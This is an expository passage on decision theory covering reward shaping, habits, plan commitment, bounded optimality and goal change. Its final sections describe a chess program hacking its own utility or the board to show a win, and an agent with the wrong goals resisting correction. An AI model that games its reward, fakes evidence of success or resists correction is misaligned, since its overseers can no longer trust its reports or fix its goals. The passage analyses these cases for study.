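The difference between values and changes in value matters in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may almost never find it. Programmers therefore often add bonuses for making progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These bonuses can teach the program the wrong behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received bonuses for getting closer. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonuses repeatedly.

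Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and described a safe form. We give each situation *s* a number, its *potential* Φ(*s*), and the bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Suppose the potential is 0 at home, 2 in the car, 5 at the shop and 0 once the task is over.

| Step | Bonus |
| --- | --- |
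| From home to the car | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| From the car to the shop | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| From the shop to the end of the task | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| From the car back home | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Getting in and out of the car earns 2 − 2 = 0, so there is nothing to gain from doing it all day. The complete trip earns 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. In general, if an agent passes through the situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, its bonuses are

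[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the last potential is always 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore change every policy's expected total by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

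Many systems also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that is *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. For the terms to cancel as before, the bonus has to be γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). The step at time *t* then contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ), and the next step subtracts γᵗ⁺¹Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁). If the task goes on for ever, the term left over from the latest step shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits.

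The ideal potential is the value function. At home the woman's prospects are worth 0.855. Getting into the car leaves them unchanged, so the bonus is 0, and ordering the pizza gives 0.7 − 0.855 = −0.155. A program that looked only one step ahead would therefore choose correctly. A programmer who already knew the value function would not need to train the program. Ng and colleagues give ways to build rougher potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals reached so far.

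*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Unless the programmer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards could make the program learn a worse policy, except multiplying them all by the same positive number.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose two agents both plan perfectly. The first gets a reward only for chocolate. The second gets the same reward plus the bonuses in the table, as if it enjoyed getting into cars and arriving at shops and hated going home. The same policies are best for both agents in every environment, so we can never tell them apart by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann could fit opposite goals to one policy because they let the quality of the planning vary, but here both agents plan perfectly.

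The second agent's extra rewards cancel over any complete history, so the two agents' utility functions over whole histories differ only by a constant, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not determine. We can't find out how the utility is spread over the steps, but this makes no difference to what the agent is trying to bring about. The example therefore doesn't prove that behaviour can't distinguish terminal values from instrumental ones.

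Other ambiguities are more serious. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which ones remain even with unlimited data of different kinds. If we only ever see the woman drive to a well-stocked shop, she might want chocolate or she might like being in shops. Those are different aims, and no cancelling makes them the same. The paper notes that data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity, and the earthquake provides a second task. She will then stay at home if she wants chocolate, but go anyway if she likes shops.

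### The devaluation test

Psychologists have run a similar test on animals since the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new from pressing it. Pressing the lever should lose its value as soon as the nausea changes what the rats want, just as the woman's means should lose its value as soon as the earthquake changes what she believes.

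After moderate training, rats do press less for the devalued food, but the psychologist Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that they keep pressing after long training. The usual explanation is that two systems control behaviour. A goal-directed system selects actions based on what they will lead to and how much the animal wants it now. A habit system links a cue, such as the sight of the lever, directly to a response, and repetition strengthens the link. Damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, can disrupt goal-directed learning and leave habits intact, and damage to another part can do the reverse.

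Long training can make animals keep working for a devalued reward, but the effect depends on details such as the type of reward. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, a 2021 experiment with mice, only the animals trained briefly pressed less for the devalued reward. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a 2017 experiment, rats that worked for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation, while rats that worked for grain pellets did not, although both groups had performed similarly in training. Each group had only five rats.

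### Attempts to produce habits in people

Before de Wit and colleagues published their work, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, with 31 participants. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and the last two closely copied Tricomi's. The final column below contains Bayes factors. A value of 4 means the results are four times as likely if training length doesn't change the effect of devaluation as if it does.

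| Experiment | Participants | Task | Amount of training | Bayes factor for no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| 2 | 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| 3A | 64 | Press a key for sweets or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
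| 3B | 51 | Press a key for sweets or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

In experiment 1A, the researchers devalued one response by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. People then made 74% fewer presses to protect that wrist and only 2% fewer to protect the other. Only the results of experiment 1B favour an effect of training, and they do so very weakly. Even there, the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least.

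So people recalculated well, and thousands of repetitions made no measurable difference. This doesn't show that human habits are weak, because participants still made some responses for devalued rewards, especially in the last two experiments. The longest training also lasted only three days, while a diary study that De Wit and colleagues mention found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing.

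Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory, using a phone game in which a spaceship searched a planet for gold worth real money. The 133 participants could play whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold, and about one in three found some. On the third day for one group, and on the tenth day for two others, the game displayed a notice that the warehouse was full, so for the rest of the day visits cost gold and could earn none.

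In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, visits fell from the previous day by about 88% after short training, and by 77% and 72% in the two groups with long training. Adams found the same pattern in rats, although people with long training still stopped most of their visits. Other measures from the same experiment don't support this pattern. A flexibility index that the researchers had specified in advance averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. They also had to replace their planned statistical model because it didn't suit such variable data.

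Habits may be easier to detect in the first second or so of a response. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, had people learn which keys moved a character through a small maze, with either 200 or 600 practice trials. They then introduced a second character, for which two of the keys had swapped roles. In the final test, the characters alternated at random and people could correct their mistakes. In the main experiment, with 92 participants, those with more practice made more errors that matched the well-practised keys, mostly about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the character reached its position. The difference between the groups had largely disappeared by two to three seconds.

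Oh and Collins changed which key worked, not how much people wanted the result, so their experiment isn't a devaluation test. It suggests that practice can prepare a response before the person has worked out whether it still serves the goal, and that with enough time the person usually works this out before responding.

These experiments don't show exactly what practice stores. It could be an out-of-date value, like the 0.855 for being in the car, or only a link between a cue and a movement, with no value attached. Some researchers had expected an out-of-date value, and they measured how far people rely on stored values in a separate task, where a learner can either repeat whatever was rewarded before or work out where each choice leads. According to de Wit and colleagues, people who worked out the consequences also adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on stored values didn't predict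 who would keep responding for a reward they no longer wanted.

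## Plans, commitment and the cost of deliberation

Habits and plans both spare an agent the work of thinking through an act's consequences again, but the agent makes a plan on purpose and can revise it. In Yudkowsky's system, a plan is one long action that the agent chooses once. The system doesn't specify whether the agent should think again halfway through.

### One choice or many

An agent that acts more than once can apply decision theory in two ways. It can choose a complete policy at the start and follow it whatever happens, or it can make a new choice at each step, taking into account what it expects to choose later.

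Suppose the agent will make an observation *e* and then act. Under a policy π it performs the act π(*e*), so the policy's expected utility at the start is

EU(π) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(π(*e*) | *e*)

where the sum runs over the possible observations, and EU(π(*e*) | *e*) is the expected utility of the act once the agent has observed *e*. Each act appears in only one term. The best policy therefore contains the best act for each observation, and an agent that waits for the observation before choosing will pick the same act, unless several tie. With more steps, the argument works back from the last one, as in backward induction.

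So the two methods agree for an agent that maximises expected utility, keeps the same utility function throughout, and changes its probabilities only by updating them on what it observes, provided that the probability of each observation does not depend on the policy. This last condition fails for the robot that applied to be a security guard, because it would not have been hired if its policy had been to steal.

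Frieda, who faced one of the Allais choices in two stages, broke a different condition. She doesn't evaluate plans by expected utility, so her best plan at the start included a risk that she no longer wanted to take when she reached it. Evaluating plans in another way can also make the best plan harder to find. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, study a more permissive alternative to expected utility, under which backward induction can miss the best plan. They prove that finding the best plan is computationally hard unless it may include random choices.

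### When preferences reverse over time

People's preferences often change. Suppose a woman values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1 + D), a pattern psychologists call *hyperbolic discounting*. She can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11, and she makes the final choice on day 10.

| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
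| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

If she chose a policy on day 0, she would choose to wait for the 15, but if she chooses on day 10, she takes the 10, even though she has learned nothing in between. Her preference reverses because an extra day's delay halves the value of an immediate reward but takes only a twelfth off the value of one ten days away. If she instead multiplied a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, the 15 would be worth 1.35 times as much as the 10 whenever she compared them, and her preference would never reverse.

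Decision theorists distinguish three ways of responding to such a reversal. A *naive* agent makes the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will actually choose later and makes the best choice now given that prediction. A *resolute* agent makes the plan that looks best now and sticks to it even after her preference has changed.

To see how all three differ, suppose that on day 0 the woman can also give up 1 of the 15 to cancel the earlier reward.

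| | On day 0 | On day 10 | Result | Value seen from day 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Plans to wait and sees no need to pay | Takes the 10 | 10 on day 10 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to cancel the earlier reward | Has no choice | 14 on day 11 | 1.17 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait and doesn't pay | Waits | 15 on day 11 | 1.25 |

The sophisticated woman would give up as much as 4.09 of the 15, since the remaining 10.91 would be worth 0.91 to her on day 0. If she could not cancel the earlier reward, she would take the 10 like the naive woman, but she would have predicted that choice.

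Resolute choice gives the best result by the standards of day 0. The main objection is that on day 10 the woman prefers the 10, and the only reason not to take it is a decision she made when her preferences were different. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, argued that resolute agents do better because they don't have to pay to restrain themselves. But by the standards of day 10, she is giving up something worth 10 for something worth 7.5. Frieda had a better reason to override her preference, because that preference was arguably only a view about means. The resolution also has to hold, since a woman who resolves to wait and then gives in does no better than the naive one.

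Sophisticated choice can seem too forgiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but is very unlikely to write the review if he accepts the commission. A sophisticated professor declines. Yet it also seems that he ought to accept and write the review, and he can't both accept and decline. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to any view on which someone can't do everything he ought to do. One way to avoid this conflict is to say that the professor ought to accept. That may be the right verdict on the professor, but an editor who needs the review would still be wise to ask someone else.

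The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a middle course, on which people should usually stick to a plan if they expect to regret abandoning it. If the woman will wish on day 12 that she had waited, she has a reason to wait. In a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink. A resolute agent would drink the toxin, but on Bratman's view you should abandon the plan, because once you have been paid you won't regret not drinking. You may then be unable to form the intention at midnight, in which case you won't get the money.

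### Intentions as partial plans

Bratman's advice about regret is part of a larger theory he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are a separate kind of mental state from beliefs and desires, and are mostly parts of plans that people leave incomplete and fill in later.

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday. She hasn't yet chosen a flight, so the intention gives her a problem to solve. It also limits what she considers. If a friend mentions a concert on Saturday, she doesn't work out the expected utility of going, because it conflicts with her plan. The intention also leads her to look for another flight if the airline cancels hers. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expresses these three roles in formal logic by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. The woman would still reconsider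 the trip if she learned that her house was on fire.

Plans also have to be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that a person violates some requirement if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. This wording excludes side effects that she merely expects. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that it will hurt must intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain. If an anaesthetic works unexpectedly well, she won't look for another way to hurt the patient.

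A utility function can't represent this difference. In the dentist's case, the outcome "tooth out, with pain" has a single utility, and the pain is equally probable whether she intends it or only expects it. A utility function also doesn't show which of two equally good options an agent has chosen. Suppose the woman likes the morning and evening flights equally and settles on the morning one. She now has a reason to ask a neighbour to feed the cat from the morning onwards, but her utilities for the two flights haven't changed. If she ran Yudkowsky's system again, it could just as well return the evening flight. Designers of one family of AI systems therefore represent intentions separately. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe agents whose beliefs represent information, whose desires represent motivation, and whose intentions represent the results of deliberation.

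If we added "sticks to her plan" to the outcomes and gave it some utility, people could make a foolish act worth doing just by deciding to do it, which Bratman thought was absurd. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood instead brings intentions into decision theory by treating a choice as the event of forming or revising an intention, and judging it by the expected value of what the agent chooses. This doesn't explain why an existing intention should narrow the next choice.

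Defenders of expected utility can reply that intentions only save effort. An agent with unlimited time could compare every policy at the start, or every act at every step, and would gain nothing by refusing to think about the concert. Bratman himself gave limited time and attention as one reason people need plans. His other reason was coordination, since the sister can shop for dinner only if she can rely on the visit.

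Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models both reasons. Part of an agent's plan has failed, and it can repair the plan or make a new one. Repairing is better when

(*c*ₙ − *c*ᵣ) − Δ + σ × (*k*ₙ − *k*ᵣ) > 0

Here *c*ₙ and *c*ᵣ are the losses from working out a new plan and from working out a repair, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the new one, *k*ₙ and *k*ᵣ are the numbers of steps that each would change, and σ is the loss to other people from each changed step. Suppose *c*ₙ and *c*ᵣ are both 0, the repaired plan is worse by 3, and it changes two steps where a new plan would change seven. Repair is then better only if 5σ is more than 3. If nobody else depends on the plan, σ is 0 and the agent should always take the better plan. Tewari concludes that when making a new plan involves no loss, only other people's reliance on the old one can justify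 keeping it.

This supports the defenders' reply, because an agent can count the cost to other people in its utility function. When revisions have a cost, Tewari's best policy looks a lot like Bratman's commitment, since the agent carries on with a plan it would never choose afresh. But Tewari's agent keeps the same preferences throughout. The woman with the delayed rewards would find firm intentions useful even if thinking took no time or effort.

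### Reconsidering in a changing world

*Introducing the Tileworld*, a 1990 paper by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulated world for testing how firmly a limited agent should stick to its plans. In the original version, a robot pushes tiles into holes on a grid while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. Researchers can adjust both the robot and its surroundings to see which way of managing deliberation suits which conditions.

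Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. The world kept changing while the agent planned. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and measured the share of available points each agent scored.

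Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning took little time, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared and ignored new ones nearby. Agents could also score higher by reconsidering their plans only after particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

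A calculation much simpler than the experiment shows why the time spent planning matters. Suppose there is always a hole ten moves away, and each move takes a minute. The bold agent plans once and makes all ten moves. The cautious agent plans before every move and switches to a new hole if the old one has disappeared. The table gives the average number of holes each reaches in 100 minutes.

| | Holes never vanish | Each hole has a 10% chance of vanishing every minute |
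| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold, thinking takes 0.1 minutes | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 0.1 minutes | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Bold, thinking takes 1 minute | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 1 minute | 5.0 | 1.3 |

When thinking takes little time, the cautious agent does slightly worse in the stable world and better in the changing one. When thinking takes as long as moving, it does worse in both, because most holes have disappeared by the time it arrives.

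### Language models that replan

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with agents based on language models. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design. It used three simple video games that don't pause while the model thinks, and measured time in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model generates. An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out a plan of several moves scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000, because the game had changed by the time it acted. An agent that made a quick decision at every step coped with the speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. At the fastest speed, running both kinds of reasoning in parallel worked best, scoring 0.58.

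Frequent planning can also hurt performance when the environment pauses while the agent thinks. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, prompted a model to write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four and so on, or never. They tested it 100 times in each of two games that paused in this way. In both, the model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In a game about finding a route through a network, the agent that planned at every step turned back most often, so the researchers suspect that new plans kept undoing the progress made under old ones.

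*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite. Its agent did best when it updated the plan at every step, and its success rate fell by about 15% when it updated only every five steps. The researchers' own method updates the plan at every step, which may have favoured that setting. The best interval probably depends on how good each new plan is as well as on how fast the world changes.

An agent that reconsiders its plan only when something surprising happens doesn't need a set interval for reconsidering. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting it replanned twice per episode on average and earned a reward of 1,533. With three other rules for when to replan, it replanned between 43 and 169 times and earned rewards of 1,480 to 1,510. This fits what Kinny and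 Georgeff found with event-driven agents.

An agent also has to decide how far ahead to commit. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned only as far as they could see with agents that guessed the hidden facts and planned all the way to the goal. Both solved similar numbers of problems. In a game of finding a coin in a set of rooms, the agents that guessed made many more failed attempts, but they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had accurate statistics about the layout. They also treated those statistics almost as certainties, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

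When circumstances change, an agent can often keep part of its plan. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user asks for reviews as well, all of that work is still valid. If the user wants to be near the airport instead, both filters have to run again, because the second used the results of the first. In tests on 1,080 changes to travel requests, keeping whatever was still valid saved 43% compared with starting again. A language model that judged each step separately achieved only 44% of the possible saving. When the model instead classified the request once and an ordinary program worked out which steps the request affected, the saving was 90% or more of what was possible.

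### Which utility functions an agent can maximise

Replanning would be easy if an agent could always find the best action quickly. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021, published in shorter form in 2022), Camara examines which utility functions allow this. He considers an agent that makes many choices at once, such as an investor choosing among assets or a shopper filling a trolley. The agent's choices are *tractable* if some program can make them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For 50 choices with two options each, trying every combination takes 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion, while a method whose steps equal the square of the number of choices takes 2,500.

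His first theorem covers utility functions that treat the choices interchangeably, as when an investor doesn't care which asset her income comes from. Maximising expected utility exactly is tractable if the function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each choice. Otherwise it is intractable, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though proposed answers can be checked quickly. So an agent who can tractably maximise such a utility function must behave as if she made each choice without considering the others.

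For an investor who cares only about her total income, this means being indifferent to risk. Risk aversion makes the choice harder. Suppose she buys two assets, each of which pays 4 either only if it rains or only if it doesn't, and the chance of rain is one half. If her utility is the square root of her total income, two assets that pay in the same weather give her an expected utility of 0.5 × √8 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.41. Two that pay in different weather give her 4 for certain, and so a utility of √4 = 2. She therefore can't choose the second asset well without knowing the first. Comparing combinations is easy with two assets, but with thousands of assets and many possible states of the world, no known method always finds the best combination in a reasonable time.

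Camara's other theorems allow the choices to differ in kind, and some of them can then interact. In his example, a shopper's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each location and then choose the location. To describe how much interaction is allowed, we draw a line between two choices whenever the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first and another that ignores the second. We then merge connected choices into groups so that every group has a line to every other. The largest possible number of groups is the *Hadwiger number*. Maximisation is tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

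The last theorem bears on whether agents should meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. For many utility functions that are too hard to maximise exactly, quick methods can guarantee at least half of the best possible expected utility. But the choices these methods make don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. Camara proves, under a similar conjecture, that a quick method whose choices do maximise the expected value of some utility function can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, however small. An agent with limited time may therefore do better by its own standards if it violates the conditions. Money-pump arguments cover only the losses from inconsistency, not the expected utility an agent may lose by being consistent.

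*Tractable Choice* applies its theorems to people as well as computer programs. Camara argues that if someone could reliably make such choices, we could use her to solve problems that have defeated computer scientists. The theorems concern the worst case, however. Suppose a method takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining 1%. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. His results therefore show that an agent can't maximise exactly in every possible case, but not how close it can come in the cases it usually meets.

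### Deciding how long to think

An agent that can't compute the best action has to decide when to stop thinking and act. The obvious rule is to keep thinking as long as the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from the delay. Suppose the woman whose sister has pneumonia could spend five minutes checking the dose of penicillin. If she expects the check to raise her sister's chance of survival by 0.08, and each minute of delay to lower it by 0.01, she should check, for a net gain of 0.03.

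But estimating the 0.08 also takes time. Whether she should spend a minute on it depends on how much a better estimate would improve her decision about whether to check, and she would have to estimate that too. If she must justify every piece of thinking by thinking about it first, she never starts. Something similar can happen to a machine that only ever makes a plan for a single starting time. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) describes cases in which a route stays valid for less time than the agent needs to compute it. The agent finishes planning, finds that it has to plan again, and may never leave its starting point, even though each round of planning takes only milliseconds. The agent can avoid this problem by computing a plan in advance that covers any starting time.

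At some point, then, the agent has to act or think without first deciding whether to. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the agent's program instead of its individual acts. Let M be the machine, L(M) the set of programs that can run on it, E the environment, and V(*l*, M, E) the expected utility of what happens when M runs program *l* in E. A program *l*\* is *bounded optimal* if

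V(*l*\*, M, E) ≥ V(*l*, M, E) for every *l* in L(M)

V already accounts for the time a program spends thinking, because the world changes while the program runs. A program therefore scores badly if it deliberates too long, whether about what to do or about how long to deliberate.

For example, suppose a machine must sort a parcel before a deadline that is equally likely to be 5 or 20 seconds away. A quick method takes 1 second and is right 80% of the time. A careful method takes 15 seconds and is right 95% of the time. A correct answer is worth 1, and a wrong or late answer is worth 0.

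| Program | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Careful method only | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Quick method only | 0.8 |
| Quick method first, then replace its answer if the careful method finishes | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875 |

The last program is the best of the three. It never calculates how long to think, because whoever chose it has already done so. Paglieri and colleagues trained an agent to do something similar. In their framework, an agent should make a new plan when the expected improvement outweighs the downsides of planning, but the agent never calculates either. They rewarded it for success and penalized it for the length of its plans until it learned when planning was worthwhile. The trained agent slightly outscored an untrained model almost nine times its size while generating 85% fewer tokens.

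Russell and Subramanian return to choosing a complete policy at the start, but only from policies that the machine can carry out. A bounded optimal program will sometimes pick an act that isn't the best available, and this isn't a fault if every program that avoids the mistake does worse elsewhere. It may well keep to its plans and ignore options that conflict with them, as Bratman's planners do, if that leaves it more time to act.

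Finding the program is usually harder than finding a single good act, but the designer can do the work once, without a deadline, and use the result many times. Russell and Subramanian also defined a less demanding standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as the best program does on the original machine. Both standards take the utility function as given, so a program that is ideal for one set of goals may do poorly if the goals change.

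## Goals that change

Yudkowsky's system has one utility function and no procedure for replacing it. But people come to want new things, and a program that can edit its own code might give itself a new goal. If an agent foresees such a change, the system has no rule for whether the agent should judge the future by its current utility function or its later one.

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and makes 10 a day. Today it can also press a button that will make it want only cakes, starting tomorrow. It could bake 15 cakes tomorrow.

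| | Today | Tomorrow | Total by today's goal | Total by the goal held each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch | 10 paperclips | 15 cakes | 10 | 25 |

Under *current-goal evaluation*, the machine judges both days by the goal it has today, so cakes count for nothing and it keeps its goal. Under *goal-at-the-time evaluation*, it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, so it switches. The machine is certain what each choice leads to, so better information wouldn't settle which method is right. The total of 25 also assumes that a cake is worth the same as a paperclip, which the two utility functions can't establish because each has an arbitrary scale.

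Tomorrow the machine will permanently stop wanting paperclips, whereas the woman's preference on day 10 reversed only temporarily. The machine will still know exactly what a paperclip is, so this problem also differs from the one de Blanc studied, in which the agent changes how it describes outcomes.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents this argument applies to. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function or the policy that it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

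| Agent | Whose goal it uses to judge tomorrow | What it expects to make tomorrow if it switches | Value of keeping | Value of switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Tomorrow's | 15 cakes | 20 | 25 |
| Ignorant | Today's | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Realistic | Today's | 15 cakes | 20 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent can do even better than switching to cakes by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. In the model, each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by the factor γ. With this utility function, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in the text interface where it enters its moves. The program can use the bug to set its own utility to 1 permanently, and it then has no reason to play well.

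The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees how its modified self would act and judges the results by its current goal. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good acts by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a self-modifying agent would not change its utility function, but he assumed that it would modify itself only if doing so was strictly better. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose either way when the options are equally good.

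"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concedes that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorems add two conditions to Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their goals. The agent must anticipate the effects of changing itself, and it must judge those effects by its current goal.

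The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent's modifications. Suppose a baker will give the machine 15 paperclips today if it switches to cakes. Switching is then worth 25 by today's goal and keeping the paperclip goal is worth 20, so even a realistic machine switches. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the evidence either, so a realistic chess program might leave its goal alone but hack the board to show a win.

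Stable goals aren't always desirable. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

None of these theorems shows that a rational agent *must* judge the future by its current goal, and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it need not. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to whatever ends one has) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument is meant to apply to agents with almost any goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality.

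Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. Because she had no cake to eat while she had the goal, they conclude that she never failed to take a means that her goal required.

A critic of the argument imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on Monday, the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall is never finished. The natural reply is that she made her mistake on Monday night, when she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one without pressing the button.

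Southan and colleagues answer that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need, but not when what you give up is the goal itself. Marian fails on the second day, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critic thinks the irrationality lies instead in neglecting a necessary means, which Marian does on the first day. Failure alone doesn't make someone irrational, since people can fail at their goals while doing everything sensible.

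A person with coherent plans intends the means that she believes her ends depend on. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* discusses Broome's version of this requirement, which applies to the ends, beliefs and intentions a person has at the same moment. Marian breaks this rule, because on the first day she intends to have a blue wall and doesn't intend to press the button. Ronya might not break it, because if she gives up her goal in the act of deciding, she never intends the end without intending the means. Broome's rule forbids a combination of attitudes, and dropping the end is one way to avoid it. So Southan and colleagues seem to be right about people who abandon a goal outright, but not about people who keep a goal and knowingly let it lapse.

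Expected utility theory is more demanding, because it treats abandoning a goal as one more action and ranks it against the others. Even if Ronya judges by the utility function she has on Monday, though, the ranking depends on what exactly that function counts:

| | Cakes she turns down | Cakes she turns down while wanting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Abandons the goal | 1 | 0 |

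She should keep the goal if she wants the number in the first column to be low, but she can abandon it without loss if she cares only about the second column. People have desires of both kinds. A commenter on *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed their desire for peace on earth, but would happily press one that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved. An agent may therefore protect one goal and be content to lose another while reasoning about means in the same way.

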